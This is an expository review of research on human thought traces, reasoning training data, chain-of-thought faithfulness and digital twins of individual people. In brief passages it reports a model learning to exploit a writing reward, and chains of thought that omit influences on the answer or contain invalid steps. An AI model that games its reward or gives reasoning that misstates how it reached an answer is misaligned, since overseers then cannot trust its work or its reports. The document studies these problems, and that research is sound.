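Jin and colleagues tested whether such notes help predict what a user will write next. They gave three leading models of the time (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) the conversation so far, with or without the user's notes, and had another model score how close each prediction came to the real message. The average score rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100 when the models could read the notes, but the predictions were still mostly wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 14.2 points and the other two gained 6 to 7 each.

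The models in this experiment read the written thoughts but were not trained on them. The result therefore shows that they contain information about what people do next, but not that a model can learn to produce such thoughts itself. Some of the gain is also unsurprising, since a user who has just written that a reply is too generic will probably ask for something more specific.

The models guessed the thoughts poorly, though newer models may do better. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap with what the user wrote and 3 means partial overlap, they averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. They did worse on reactions even though they could usually also see the user's next message. Jin and colleagues think that several thoughts usually fit the same conversation, and that the right one often depends on facts about the user that never come up.

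In another experiment, Jin and colleagues used the thoughts to improve a small chatbot. They took replies that users had privately disliked, had a model rewrite them based on the users' notes, and trained the chatbot to prefer the new versions. Its win rate on an instruction-following test rose from 22.5 to 48.1 percent, compared with 43.6 percent when the rewrites were based on the users' follow-up messages. There were about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes and 450 in the messages. This use of human thoughts improves only the chatbot's competence, because it learns what people want to read and not how they think.

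The dataset also records much less than a full stream of thought. Participants stopped to write a note when they had something to add, averaging fewer than ten notes each. Nearly three quarters of the reactions were simple approval, which reveals little about what the user was thinking. Being asked for a reason can also change what a person does next, as the Tower of Hanoi experiments found, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that expecting to annotate may have sharpened or polarized people's reasoning.

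### Filling in missing thoughts

Most human writing comes with no record of the thinking behind it, so researchers have tried to have models supply the thoughts. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method. At each point in a text, the model writes several short thoughts and then predicts the words that follow. Training makes a thought more likely if it led to better predictions than the average thought at that point.

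Suppose the text reads "She put on her coat and picked up the" and the next word is "umbrella". The model gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.4 after the thought "it is raining" and 0.1 after the thought "she is leaving for work". The average is 0.25, so the first thought's reward is log(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.47. The second thought's reward would be negative, but Zelikman and colleagues dropped negative rewards because training was more stable without them.

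A model with 7 billion weights, trained with this method on ordinary web pages, improved from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on a set of school maths problems and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on common-sense questions, without training on either test. These scores are very low by current standards, but the gains showed that a model could learn to produce useful thoughts from text alone, with no examples written by people for the purpose.

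*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as a compressed version of the thinking that produced it. The joint probability of a text X and the hidden thought Z behind it is p(Z) × p(X | Z), or how likely the thought is times how likely it is to lead to that text. A model reads the beginning of a document and its continuation and writes out a thought that could connect them. The developer then adds these thoughts to the training data. This is meant to help a model learn more from each document, as a student learns more from a proof when someone explains the skipped steps.

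In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trains an inverse model that takes a question and its correct answer and writes the reasoning in between. The inverse model learns to do this from the successful chains of thought of another model, which sees only the question. The inverse model's reasoning is then used to train the question-only model.

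Korman tested this with a very small model on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a varying target. On hard puzzles, which the question-only model solved at most a quarter of the time, training on the reconstructed reasoning raised its success rate on the first attempt from 8 to 19 percent. Further reinforcement learning reached 23 percent but needed much more computation. The gains were smaller on school maths problems. Korman suggests this is because a Countdown answer is a full expression, such as (9 + 7) + (4 × 2), which reveals most of the solution, while the answer to a maths problem is a single number.

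The same should hold for people. A long, detailed report gives a model far more evidence of a radiologist's thinking than the word "normal" does. But Korman's inverse model reconstructs another model's reasoning, not a person's, and knowing the answer can change the form of the reasoning. In one of his examples, the inverse model takes the answer apart and works backwards from the pieces. The people in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment rarely set themselves subgoals of that kind, so reasoning that teaches a model to solve such puzzles can still be a poor record of how people solve them.

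### Whether an inferred thought is the person's own

A thought can improve a prediction even if the person never had it. The woman with the umbrella may have been returning it to a friend on a dry day, but "It is raining" would earn the same reward, because the reward depends only on the words that follow. Zelikman and colleagues also point out that a perfect language model would gain nothing from writing thoughts, since it would already predict the text as well as possible. Thoughts help real models by breaking a hard calculation into easier steps, which need not be the steps the writer took.

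A method that infers thoughts from text also favours common thoughts over unusual ones. Suppose that when radiologists see a small nodule, 20 percent of the time they think "this looks suspicious", which leads to a follow-up scan 90 percent of the time. Another 2 percent of the time they think "this is harmless, but I was once sued over one like it", which always leads to a scan. If no other thought leads to a scan, suspicion accounts for nine out of ten scan recommendations (0.18 against 0.02). A model that fills in the likelier thought will be right about most recommendations but wrong about those prompted by a past lawsuit, unless something else in the radiologist's record mentions it.

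A model that considers all her reports together could infer which explanation is more likely. If she recommends scans even for nodules that nobody would find suspicious, the lawsuit explains her recommendations better than suspicion does. Prediction therefore provides some evidence about what people think, but it cannot distinguish between thoughts that would lead to the same words and actions in every recorded case, even though they might lead to different ones in a new situation.

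A thought inferred from a person's record cannot add information about that person beyond what is in the record, by the data-processing inequality, though it can help the model use what is already there. The notes in ThoughtTrace came from the users themselves, and the nine-point gain from reading them roughly measures what the models had failed to get from the conversations alone.

A developer could train an inverse model on the parts of a recording where someone thinks aloud, then use it to infer the person's thoughts during silences. The developer could easily check the model's guesses against speech left out of its training. But people tend to fall silent when a task takes up all their attention, so their spoken thoughts may be a poor guide to their unspoken ones, and the check would cover only the spoken ones.

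### Simulated students

Generated thoughts can also differ from real ones in style. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared the two using 630 remarks by ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. In one condition they gave it only the student's previous remark, and in the other they added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

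The model's remarks were much longer and more orderly than the students'. When a student said "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the whole problem and worked through to the answer. When a student said "Let's get the second hint", the model explained the entire solution, although a student who asks for a hint presumably doesn't know the solution.

Borchers and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each generated remark was to what the student said next. The average was 0.16 with little context and 0.19 with more, where 1 would be a perfect match. Those scores are hard to interpret alone, because another student might not have said the same thing either. A more informative comparison is how closely remarks followed from the preceding context. The model's remarks did so much more closely than the students' own, and the gap doubled from 0.22 to 0.44 when the model had more context. The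 model used the extra information to make its remarks tidier, whereas students jumped about and left things unresolved.

The model also overestimated the students. They got about 36 percent of the steps right, but when the model was asked for the probability that a student would get the next step right, its answers averaged 69 percent with little context and 83 percent with more. It was barely better than chance at predicting which steps a student would get right. When it had to answer yes or no instead, its overall estimates were closer, but it was no better at predicting which steps those would be.

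Borchers and colleagues suggest that language models have learned mostly from polished explanations by experts, and that they lack a limited working memory that would make them stop halfway through a sentence. The study was small, covered one subject and used simple instructions with an older model, though a second model showed the same pattern. A newer model with examples of real student speech in its instructions might do considerably better.

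Thoughts like these would make poor training data for a clone of a student. In BabyAI, thoughts helped because they matched the actions that followed. If a developer filled a student's silences with GPT-4.1's remarks, the data would often pair a correct explanation with a wrong answer, and the clone would learn either to ignore its thoughts or to stop making the student's mistakes. Borchers and colleagues think a faithful simulation will probably require fine-tuning on real think-alouds and checking the results against what students say.

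## Human and machine-written reasoning as training data

The remarks that GPT-4.1 wrote for Borchers and colleagues were too orderly and too knowledgeable to pass for a student's. That is a fault in a copy of a student, but a developer who only wants a model to solve chemistry problems might prefer such remarks. In direct comparisons, models have usually learned to reason better from machine-written solutions than from human ones. However, the people in these experiments wrote their solutions for a reader, and none of the experiments used recordings of people thinking aloud.

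### Fifty problems, solved by people and by a model

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on different sets of solutions to the same 50 competition maths problems. A base model has been pretrained but not trained further. The machine-written solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought with checks and changes of approach before it answers. Researchers call training one model on another's outputs distillation.

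QwQ generated 512 solutions to each problem, and Du and colleagues kept one that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned a model on only 20 of QwQ's solutions and tested it on 256 problems from high-school competitions held in 2024 and 2025. It got 17.1 percent of its single attempts right, while a specialised maths model with more than twice as many weights got 11.7 percent. Du and colleagues think the training changed how the model used what it already knew, because 20 solutions cannot teach much mathematics. The same training did not lift two smaller models above the specialised one, so the base model probably needs to be fairly capable before training.

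The human solutions came from volunteers who had competed in mathematics and were now students, professors and engineers. They wrote down their thinking in great detail and were told not to imitate the style of reasoning models. The researchers then revised the solutions three times. The second version had headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, the third added simple special cases, and the fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. A language model then edited the fourth version to add checks and reflection.

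The table gives average lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words). The last column shows how often the most common of 64 answers was right.

| Solutions used for training | Average length | Single attempts right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 by the reasoning model | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| 50 by people, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Second version, with headings | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
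| Third version, with special cases | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Fourth version, in order of discovery | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The same, but the editing model also saw examples of machine reasoning | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| None (the specialised maths model) | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

The model trained on the first human version got half as many single attempts right as the specialised model, but its most common answer across repeated attempts was right almost as often. It could apparently still find many of the answers, but inconsistently.

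Some simple explanations for the gap don't fit the results. The model still scored 19.7 percent when Du and colleagues trained it on shorter machine solutions, which averaged about 2,400 tokens and were shorter than any of the four human versions. Removing the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" from the machine solutions lowered the score only to 18.7 percent, and adding such phrases to the human solutions had not helped. Machine solutions with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones, giving a score of 21.2 percent.

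Du and colleagues suggest that the human solutions, written by several people, varied too much in style for a model to learn what they have in common from only 50 examples. They also noticed that people usually write up a solution after they have found it. A model might work out that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that the third equals them, then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. A person who already knows this tends to say so first and justify it afterwards. The fourth version was meant to correct this, but it did no better than the first. Rearranging a finished solution may not be enough, since the writer has probably forgotten many of the ideas she tried and dropped.

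Editing by a language model raised the fourth version's score from 4.5 percent to 7.8 percent in one case and 10.0 percent in the other. The more successful edit cut the text by more than half, leaving less of what the volunteers had written, so the improvement probably came from the text's form.

### Text the model might have written itself

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) propose that machine-written solutions work better than human ones because they are closer to what the model being trained would have written itself. They fine-tuned small models on competition maths problems, with solutions written either by humans or by a larger model. Two of the small models reached 17 and 19 percent with the human solutions and up to 23 percent with the machine-written ones.

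The training penalty is higher for text that is less familiar to the model. Suppose the model gives the typical word of a machine solution a probability of 0.5 and the typical word of a human solution a probability of 0.25. The penalties are then 0.69 and 1.39 per word, and part of the training on the human solution will teach the model to imitate an unfamiliar way of writing. Chandra and colleagues found that the penalty started higher on the human solutions, and that training worked better on a language model's paraphrases of those solutions than on the originals.

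Distribution shift may be a related problem. Human solutions, like the expert laps that trained the kart clone, may not prepare a model for the situations it gets into by itself.

If familiarity is what matters, these results reflect the models as much as they reflect human reasoning, and a model with different pretraining might learn more easily from human solutions. Du and colleagues still think that carefully curated human solutions could work, and they have released theirs for others to try. Paraphrasing would be a poor remedy for a developer who wants person fidelity, because it removes some of what makes a particular person's reasoning recognizable.

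### Training without worked examples

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed that a model could learn to reason at length without fine-tuning on anyone's worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. To make the first, R1-Zero, the developers told a base model to write out its reasoning before its answer and trained it by reinforcement learning. A program rewarded the model for getting the final answer right and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, regardless of what the reasoning said.

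The model made 16 attempts at each question. To decide how strongly to encourage or discourage an attempt, the training method subtracts the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and each right answer earns 1 and each wrong answer earns 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes the words of the right attempts more likely, including any that had nothing to do with reaching the answer. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

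R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's. Its reasoning also became much longer. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common.

DeepSeek's researchers argue that human reasoning traces are hard to collect in large numbers, carry people's cognitive biases and prevent a model from finding better, non-human ways to reason. They add that people's solutions often leave out the steps of reflecting on and checking their work. Such omissions may help explain the results of Du and colleagues, whose volunteers wrote in unusual detail but probably still left out much of what they had tried.

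The claim that human examples limit a model is convincing if the model is trained only to imitate them, since a perfect copy of a person does no better than the person. It is less convincing if reinforcement learning follows, because the model can then learn to do better than its examples. DeepSeek's second model, R1, is evidence of this.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. For R1, the developers therefore began by fine-tuning the base model on thousands of examples of what they call a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process". They then used reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for keeping to one language. An early version trained on the examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0 percent on the AIME, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples.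 The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent, slightly above R1-Zero, but scored lower than R1-Zero on some other tests, such as a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8 versus 88.1 percent).

The developers thus restored the examples mainly to make the reasoning readable, which also matters to people who want to oversee AI. The language reward slightly reduced performance. R1's reasoning sounds more like a person's than R1-Zero's does because its developers trained it to, so this similarity in the text is not evidence that R1 thinks more like a person.

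This kind of training needs answers that a program can check reliably. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek's researchers used human annotation and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the reward instead of writing better. A hospital could check a radiologist's clone against biopsy results, but scoring how well the clone explains an uncertain finding with a program would be much harder.

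### Reasoning habits from pretraining

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no human reasoning examples, but its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that this text contained many examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning can only encourage what a model already sometimes produces, and the base model solved some AIME problems before that stage began. The researchers also found that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the reasoning in the base model's training data was not purely human.

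Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the source of these habits in OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages often used for pretraining. They had a language model list phrases typical of a sudden change of mind and searched the collection for similar passages. Many matches came from discussion forums, where one person proposes an approach, another points out a mistake and a third suggests something else.

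Yeo and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that long chains of thought originated in human conversation. Forums make up a large part of OpenWebMath and would produce many matches anyway. If the hypothesis is right, a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" may be following a pattern it learned from people correcting each other. The text would then resemble an argument among several people more than the thoughts of one person working alone, who may notice a mistake without putting it into words.

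Yeo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a small maths model and counted words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" in its solutions. The model's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 52.0 to 77.4 percent, but these words, some of which it already used before this training, did not become noticeably more common. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning mostly recombines skills that a model acquired in pretraining, but leave this to future work to investigate. R1-Zero did start to write "wait" more often, so the effect on style seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on its size.

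### What a model learns from a flawed solution

Incorrect solutions also worked as training data in a larger experiment than Du and colleagues'. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model generate 48,000 solutions to 3,000 maths problems; 22,222 reached the right answer and 25,778 did not. They then fine-tuned several base models on either the right solutions or the wrong ones.

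Models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on right ones and improved 94.7 percent as much. If a base model scored 20 percent and training on right solutions raised its score to 40, training on wrong ones would raise it to about 39. One model improved by 21.5 percentage points on problems for which it had seen only wrong answers, compared with 23.3 points after training on right answers.

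In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model only on solutions to problems it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. This helped it on new problems almost as much as training on solutions to a random selection of problems did. The model could have learned few new facts from this training. Yu and colleagues therefore think that distillation mainly teaches a model how to divide a problem into parts, carry a long argument through, and use knowledge it already has.

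Yu and colleagues compared two training penalties, and the results fit this explanation. A logarithmic penalty corrects a model much more strongly on words it gave a low probability. At a probability of 0.01, the correction is 100 times as strong as under a linear penalty, which falls at a constant rate as the probability rises. The linear penalty worked well on short, routine solutions but badly on long ones, which averaged about 9,000 tokens. The researchers think this is because the reasoning in long solutions changes course many times, and a model that fails to learn the hard-to-predict words at those points can't keep its reasoning coherent.

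A solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly right. If the only error in a 30-step solution is that 7 × 8 became 54, the other 29 steps may be good examples of how to proceed. Correctness mattered much more when Chandra and colleagues trained models on Countdown, the puzzle Korman used, which their models could barely solve beforehand. The models solved 16 to 21 percent of the puzzles after training on wrong solutions, compared with 34 to 38 percent after training on right ones. Flawed reasoning may be good enough to bring out a skill the model already has but less useful for teaching it a new one.

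Solutions built from prescribed steps seem to make worse training data than reasoning that a model developed during its own training. Yeo and colleagues built long solutions by prompting models to clarify a problem, divide it up, solve each part and reflect on the result. A model trained on these solutions scored 48.2 percent on a maths test, while the same model trained on QwQ's reasoning scored 54.1 percent. On a test covering many subjects, the scores were 18.1 and 32.0 percent, respectively.

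### Useful to a model, hard for people to follow

Reasoning that trains a model well can be unpleasant to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) gave models lists of facts about a person's career and asked questions such as who else employed him while he worked at a certain university. They fine-tuned models on four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought, summaries of those chains, explanations of those chains, and short rule-generated traces that named the question type and the relevant fact.

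All but one of the models tested answered most accurately after training on R1's own reasoning. But when 100 people rated the four kinds of reasoning, 25 per kind, R1's came last. It averaged 3.39 out of 5 on questions about how easy it was to follow, while the rule-built traces scored between 4.56 and 4.86. Yet training on the rule-built traces gave the worst results. A person can answer the models' questions by finding one line in a list, so thousands of words of deliberation may have seemed especially pointless to the raters. People might be more patient with a long solution to a hard problem.

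Bhambri and colleagues also trained small models on rule-built traces that were deliberately wrong but always ended with the right answer. The results were mixed. On the career questions, one model scored 63.9 percent after training on wrong traces and 52.9 percent after training on correct ones. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, training on correct traces led to a higher score, 26.3 percent compared with 20.3 percent for wrong ones.

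One model trained on incorrect reasoning traces was asked where else a man worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. It wrote that it would use his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia, so the written reasoning did not produce the answer.

A companion study, *Beyond Semantics* (2025), found a similar result in models trained from scratch to solve mazes. The training data included the steps of a search program, and according to Bhambri and colleagues, the models remained accurate even when those steps were swapped between mazes. For these models, at least, a trace could help without describing how to solve the maze it was paired with.

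### Did the written steps produce the answer?

If a clone's chain of thought matched a person's thought trace, that would be evidence that the clone reproduces the person's thinking only if the clone had actually used those steps. Researchers have several ways to test whether a model used the steps it wrote, but each covers only part of the question.

One way to test whether a chain of thought reports what influenced an answer is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer to C, the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment had much the same design. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), found that a chain of thought may omit important influences on the answer. A failed test shows that the chain of thought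 left something out, but passing is weaker evidence that it is complete, because it may still omit influences that the researcher did not plant.

Another method, truncation, stops the reasoning early and makes the model answer immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence to see when the answer last changed. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32 percent of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after reaching its final answer. The researchers also trained a simple detector to recognize when the answer had stopped changing. Ending the reasoning there saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

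The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the shares of cases in which Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point, ignoring brief flips:

| Task | Answer changed |
|---|---|
| Maths problems with numerical answers | 76.5% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% |

The paper's title describes the model's choice of tools much better than its mathematics. On most maths problems, the model gave a different answer when it had to answer immediately, so the reasoning seems to have affected its answers. On much harder tests, Datta and colleagues found that between 32 and 67 percent of the reasoning came after a model last changed its answer. They did not test the largest models.

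Text written after the model's answer last changes may be a real check that confirms the answer, rather than an explanation made up afterwards. Truncation shows only which answer the model gives when interrupted, and an early guess on a four-choice question has a one in four chance of being right by luck. The test can show that a stretch of reasoning was unnecessary for the answer, but not what the model was doing while writing it.

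A third approach is to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if a researcher changes a train's travel time in the reasoning from three hours to four, a model that relies on its written steps should give a longer distance. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) made a more drastic change by inserting a complete, correct solution into a model's reasoning on AIME problems, worded as if the model had just produced it, and letting the model continue.

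The models often went on for thousands of tokens, doubting the solution or abandoning it for a wrong one. One accepted the correct answer only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, with a remark about the time it had left. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues take this as a sign that the chain of thought may not support the models' reasoning in any meaningful way. However, their study was small and preliminary, and the models may have read the solution and distrusted it, as a mathematician might if she found a stranger's solution in the middle of her notes. The experiment shows that a conclusion in the text does not determine the model's answer, but the text may still affect the answer in other ways.

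Even when an answer depends on the text of the reasoning, a model may not use the words as a reader would. It could be responding to the length of the reasoning, its layout or some pattern that people don't notice. Changing one step at a time helps test for this, because a model that follows the meaning should change its answer predictably.

Another test is whether each step of the reasoning is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes models trained on artificial school maths problems in which a program can verify every line. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning, although the models had trained only on valid reasoning and had no incentive to hide anything. The paper notes that this does not measure faithfulness. A model may have worked out the answer correctly inside the network and written down something else, or it may have followed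 its invalid steps and reached the right answer by luck.

### Better reasoning or a closer copy

A developer who wants a competent model has little reason to pay for human thought traces when a program can check the answers and a good reasoning model is available to learn from. Human traces are slow and expensive to collect, as MIRI found, whereas Du and colleagues needed only 20 machine-written solutions, and a computer can generate thousands more. Human reasoning still contributes through pretraining text, and people are still needed to write hard questions and to judge work that no program can score, as Mercor's doctors do.

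Human traces could also be worth buying for skills that are rare in existing text. The Countdown results suggest that the content of the examples matters more when a model lacks a skill, and a reasoning model cannot supply good examples of a skill it lacks. A radiologist's remarks while reading an unusual kind of scan might teach a model more than another solution to an algebra problem, if she can put the relevant knowledge into words.

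Process fidelity requires almost the opposite of the methods that make models better at reasoning. Those methods filter out human failings, because developers usually keep only solutions with right answers and reward only right answers. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment, for example, many players failed division problems, apparently without trying to divide. A faithful clone should fail the same problems for the same reason, but training it the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, by rewarding right answers, would teach it to divide.

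A developer who wanted process fidelity would have to train the clone on recordings of people thinking aloud, including their failures, and avoid later training that rewards correct answers. The clone's thoughts should match what people say next, and it should make the same mistakes. It would also have to pass the faithfulness tests, since a model could learn to write convincing human thoughts while reaching its answers in some other way. Passing them would not be enough, because a chain of thought can faithfully record a method that no person would use.

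By this standard, nobody knows whether training on Du and colleagues' human solutions failed. The trained model solved only about 5 percent of the test problems, but it might have learned to approach problems a little more like the volunteers did. Du and colleagues measured how often its answers were right but did not compare its mistakes with the volunteers'.

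## Copying a particular person

Du and colleagues trained their model on solutions from several volunteers, whereas a digital twin is meant to copy one person. Current twins predict people's answers to familiar survey questions fairly well, but on new questions they do little better than a guess based on the person's age, education and politics.

### Building a twin

The simplest method is to put a record of the person, such as an interview, in the prompt (the text the model continues) and tell it to answer as that person would. One model can then imitate a thousand people in turn.

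Twenty years of someone's emails may not fit in a prompt. With retrieval, a search program looks through the whole record for passages related to the question and puts only those in the prompt. If a colleague asks the radiologist's twin about a faint nodule, the program will probably find what she has written about nodules. It could easily miss the email about the lawsuit that made her cautious, because that email may not mention nodules.

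A developer can also fine-tune a model on one person's writing, or on many people's records, each paired with that person's answers to a questionnaire. A model trained on the paired records learns to predict a person's answers from their record, and it can then do so for a new person whose record is in the prompt.

Developers can also combine methods. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) describes AI twins meant to judge new acquaintances as their owners would. Each twin's prompt includes a description of its owner. The experimenters can also add a small set of extra weights shared by all the twins, or a list of numbers specific to the owner that shifts the model's internal activity, or both.

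### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made twins of 1,052 American adults. The figures below come from the November 2026 version, in which most of the twins run on Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on society, and asked follow-up questions. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, the questionnaire and the games.

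Each twin predicted its person's survey answers without seeing the answer it was predicting. Park and colleagues also dropped survey questions that overlapped too much with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
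| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Twins given only demographic details, such as age, race and political party, did barely better than a method that gave everyone the most common answer. They fell 19.1 points short of the people's own consistency. Adding the interview and survey answers closed 12.4 points of that gap (about 65 percent), and the fine-tuned model closed 14.8 points (about 77 percent).

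The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, was smaller and had scored 69.0 percent before this training. It learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, so a developer could get the same benefit only for questions that hundreds of people had already answered. It still relied mainly on the personal data, since the same model fine-tuned with demographic details alone reached only 62.2 percent.

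The often-quoted figure of 85 percent for these twins comes from the first version of the research. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' test-retest agreement, so it does not mean that the twins got 85 percent of the answers right. The same calculation gives 92 percent for the newer prompted twins, but it also gives 75 percent for a program that always picks the most common answer.

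A digital twin's accuracy can exceed a person's test-retest agreement, which is how often their own answers match when they are asked the same question again. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question on seven days out of ten, depending on her mood. Her answers on two random days agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a twin that always answers "yes" matches her 70 percent of the time. Being steadier than she is makes the twin a better predictor of her answers but not a more faithful copy of her.

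A short interview was nearly as useful as a long one. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7 percent, so how people spoke contributed little to accuracy. About one survey question in ten was answered somewhere in the interview, and for another four in ten the interview offered some basis for inferring the answer. For example, a participant who says she is studying full time probably has no supervisor at work.

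The personal data also helped the twins predict personality. On a five-point scale, twins given demographic details missed people's trait scores by 0.65 points on average, no better than predicting the average score for everyone. The interview and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47. People differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30.

The interview and survey answers did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which players decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but only by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

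Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and which values they profess, but not how far they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. This probably fits Nisbett and Wilson's findings. An interview records only a person's description of herself, and someone who sincerely calls herself generous may still keep most of a sum she could share.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

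Peng and colleagues tested twins on questions much further from the record. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Database Report*. Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a given article or apply for a given job. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 with a person's earlier answers in the prompt, answered the same questions. Some of the material had never been published, so the model could not have read about it.

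| Data about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and her twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If she answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Near misses score high, which is why even random answers score 0.629. Using all 500 of a person's answers raised accuracy by 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about her, which is less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using demographic details was too small to distinguish from chance.

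For comparison, an earlier draft of *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who answered a different set of questions twice scored 0.817 when their second answers were compared with their first.

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. The full record clearly helped on this measure, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

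Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Digital twins built only from demographic details might answer 3 for both. Twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still one point off for each. Such twins could help a campaign decide whom to contact first, but they would predict each person's answer poorly.

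Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the findings are more tentative than the main results.

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to that of a model with no personal data than to that of its own person.
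- *Stereotyping.* The twins' answers were closer still to those of twins that had only demographic details.
- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious habits.
- *Ideological biases.* Twins trusted other people more than their originals did, and they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins knew facts that their originals did not and made choices that required better reasoning.

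Famous experiments can hide the last of these. People tend to stay with the default option. The twins did not show this effect in a new, unpublished experiment, but they showed it strongly in a classic one, probably because the model's training data described the result. A developer who tests twins on textbook experiments may therefore be measuring the model's recall of published results.

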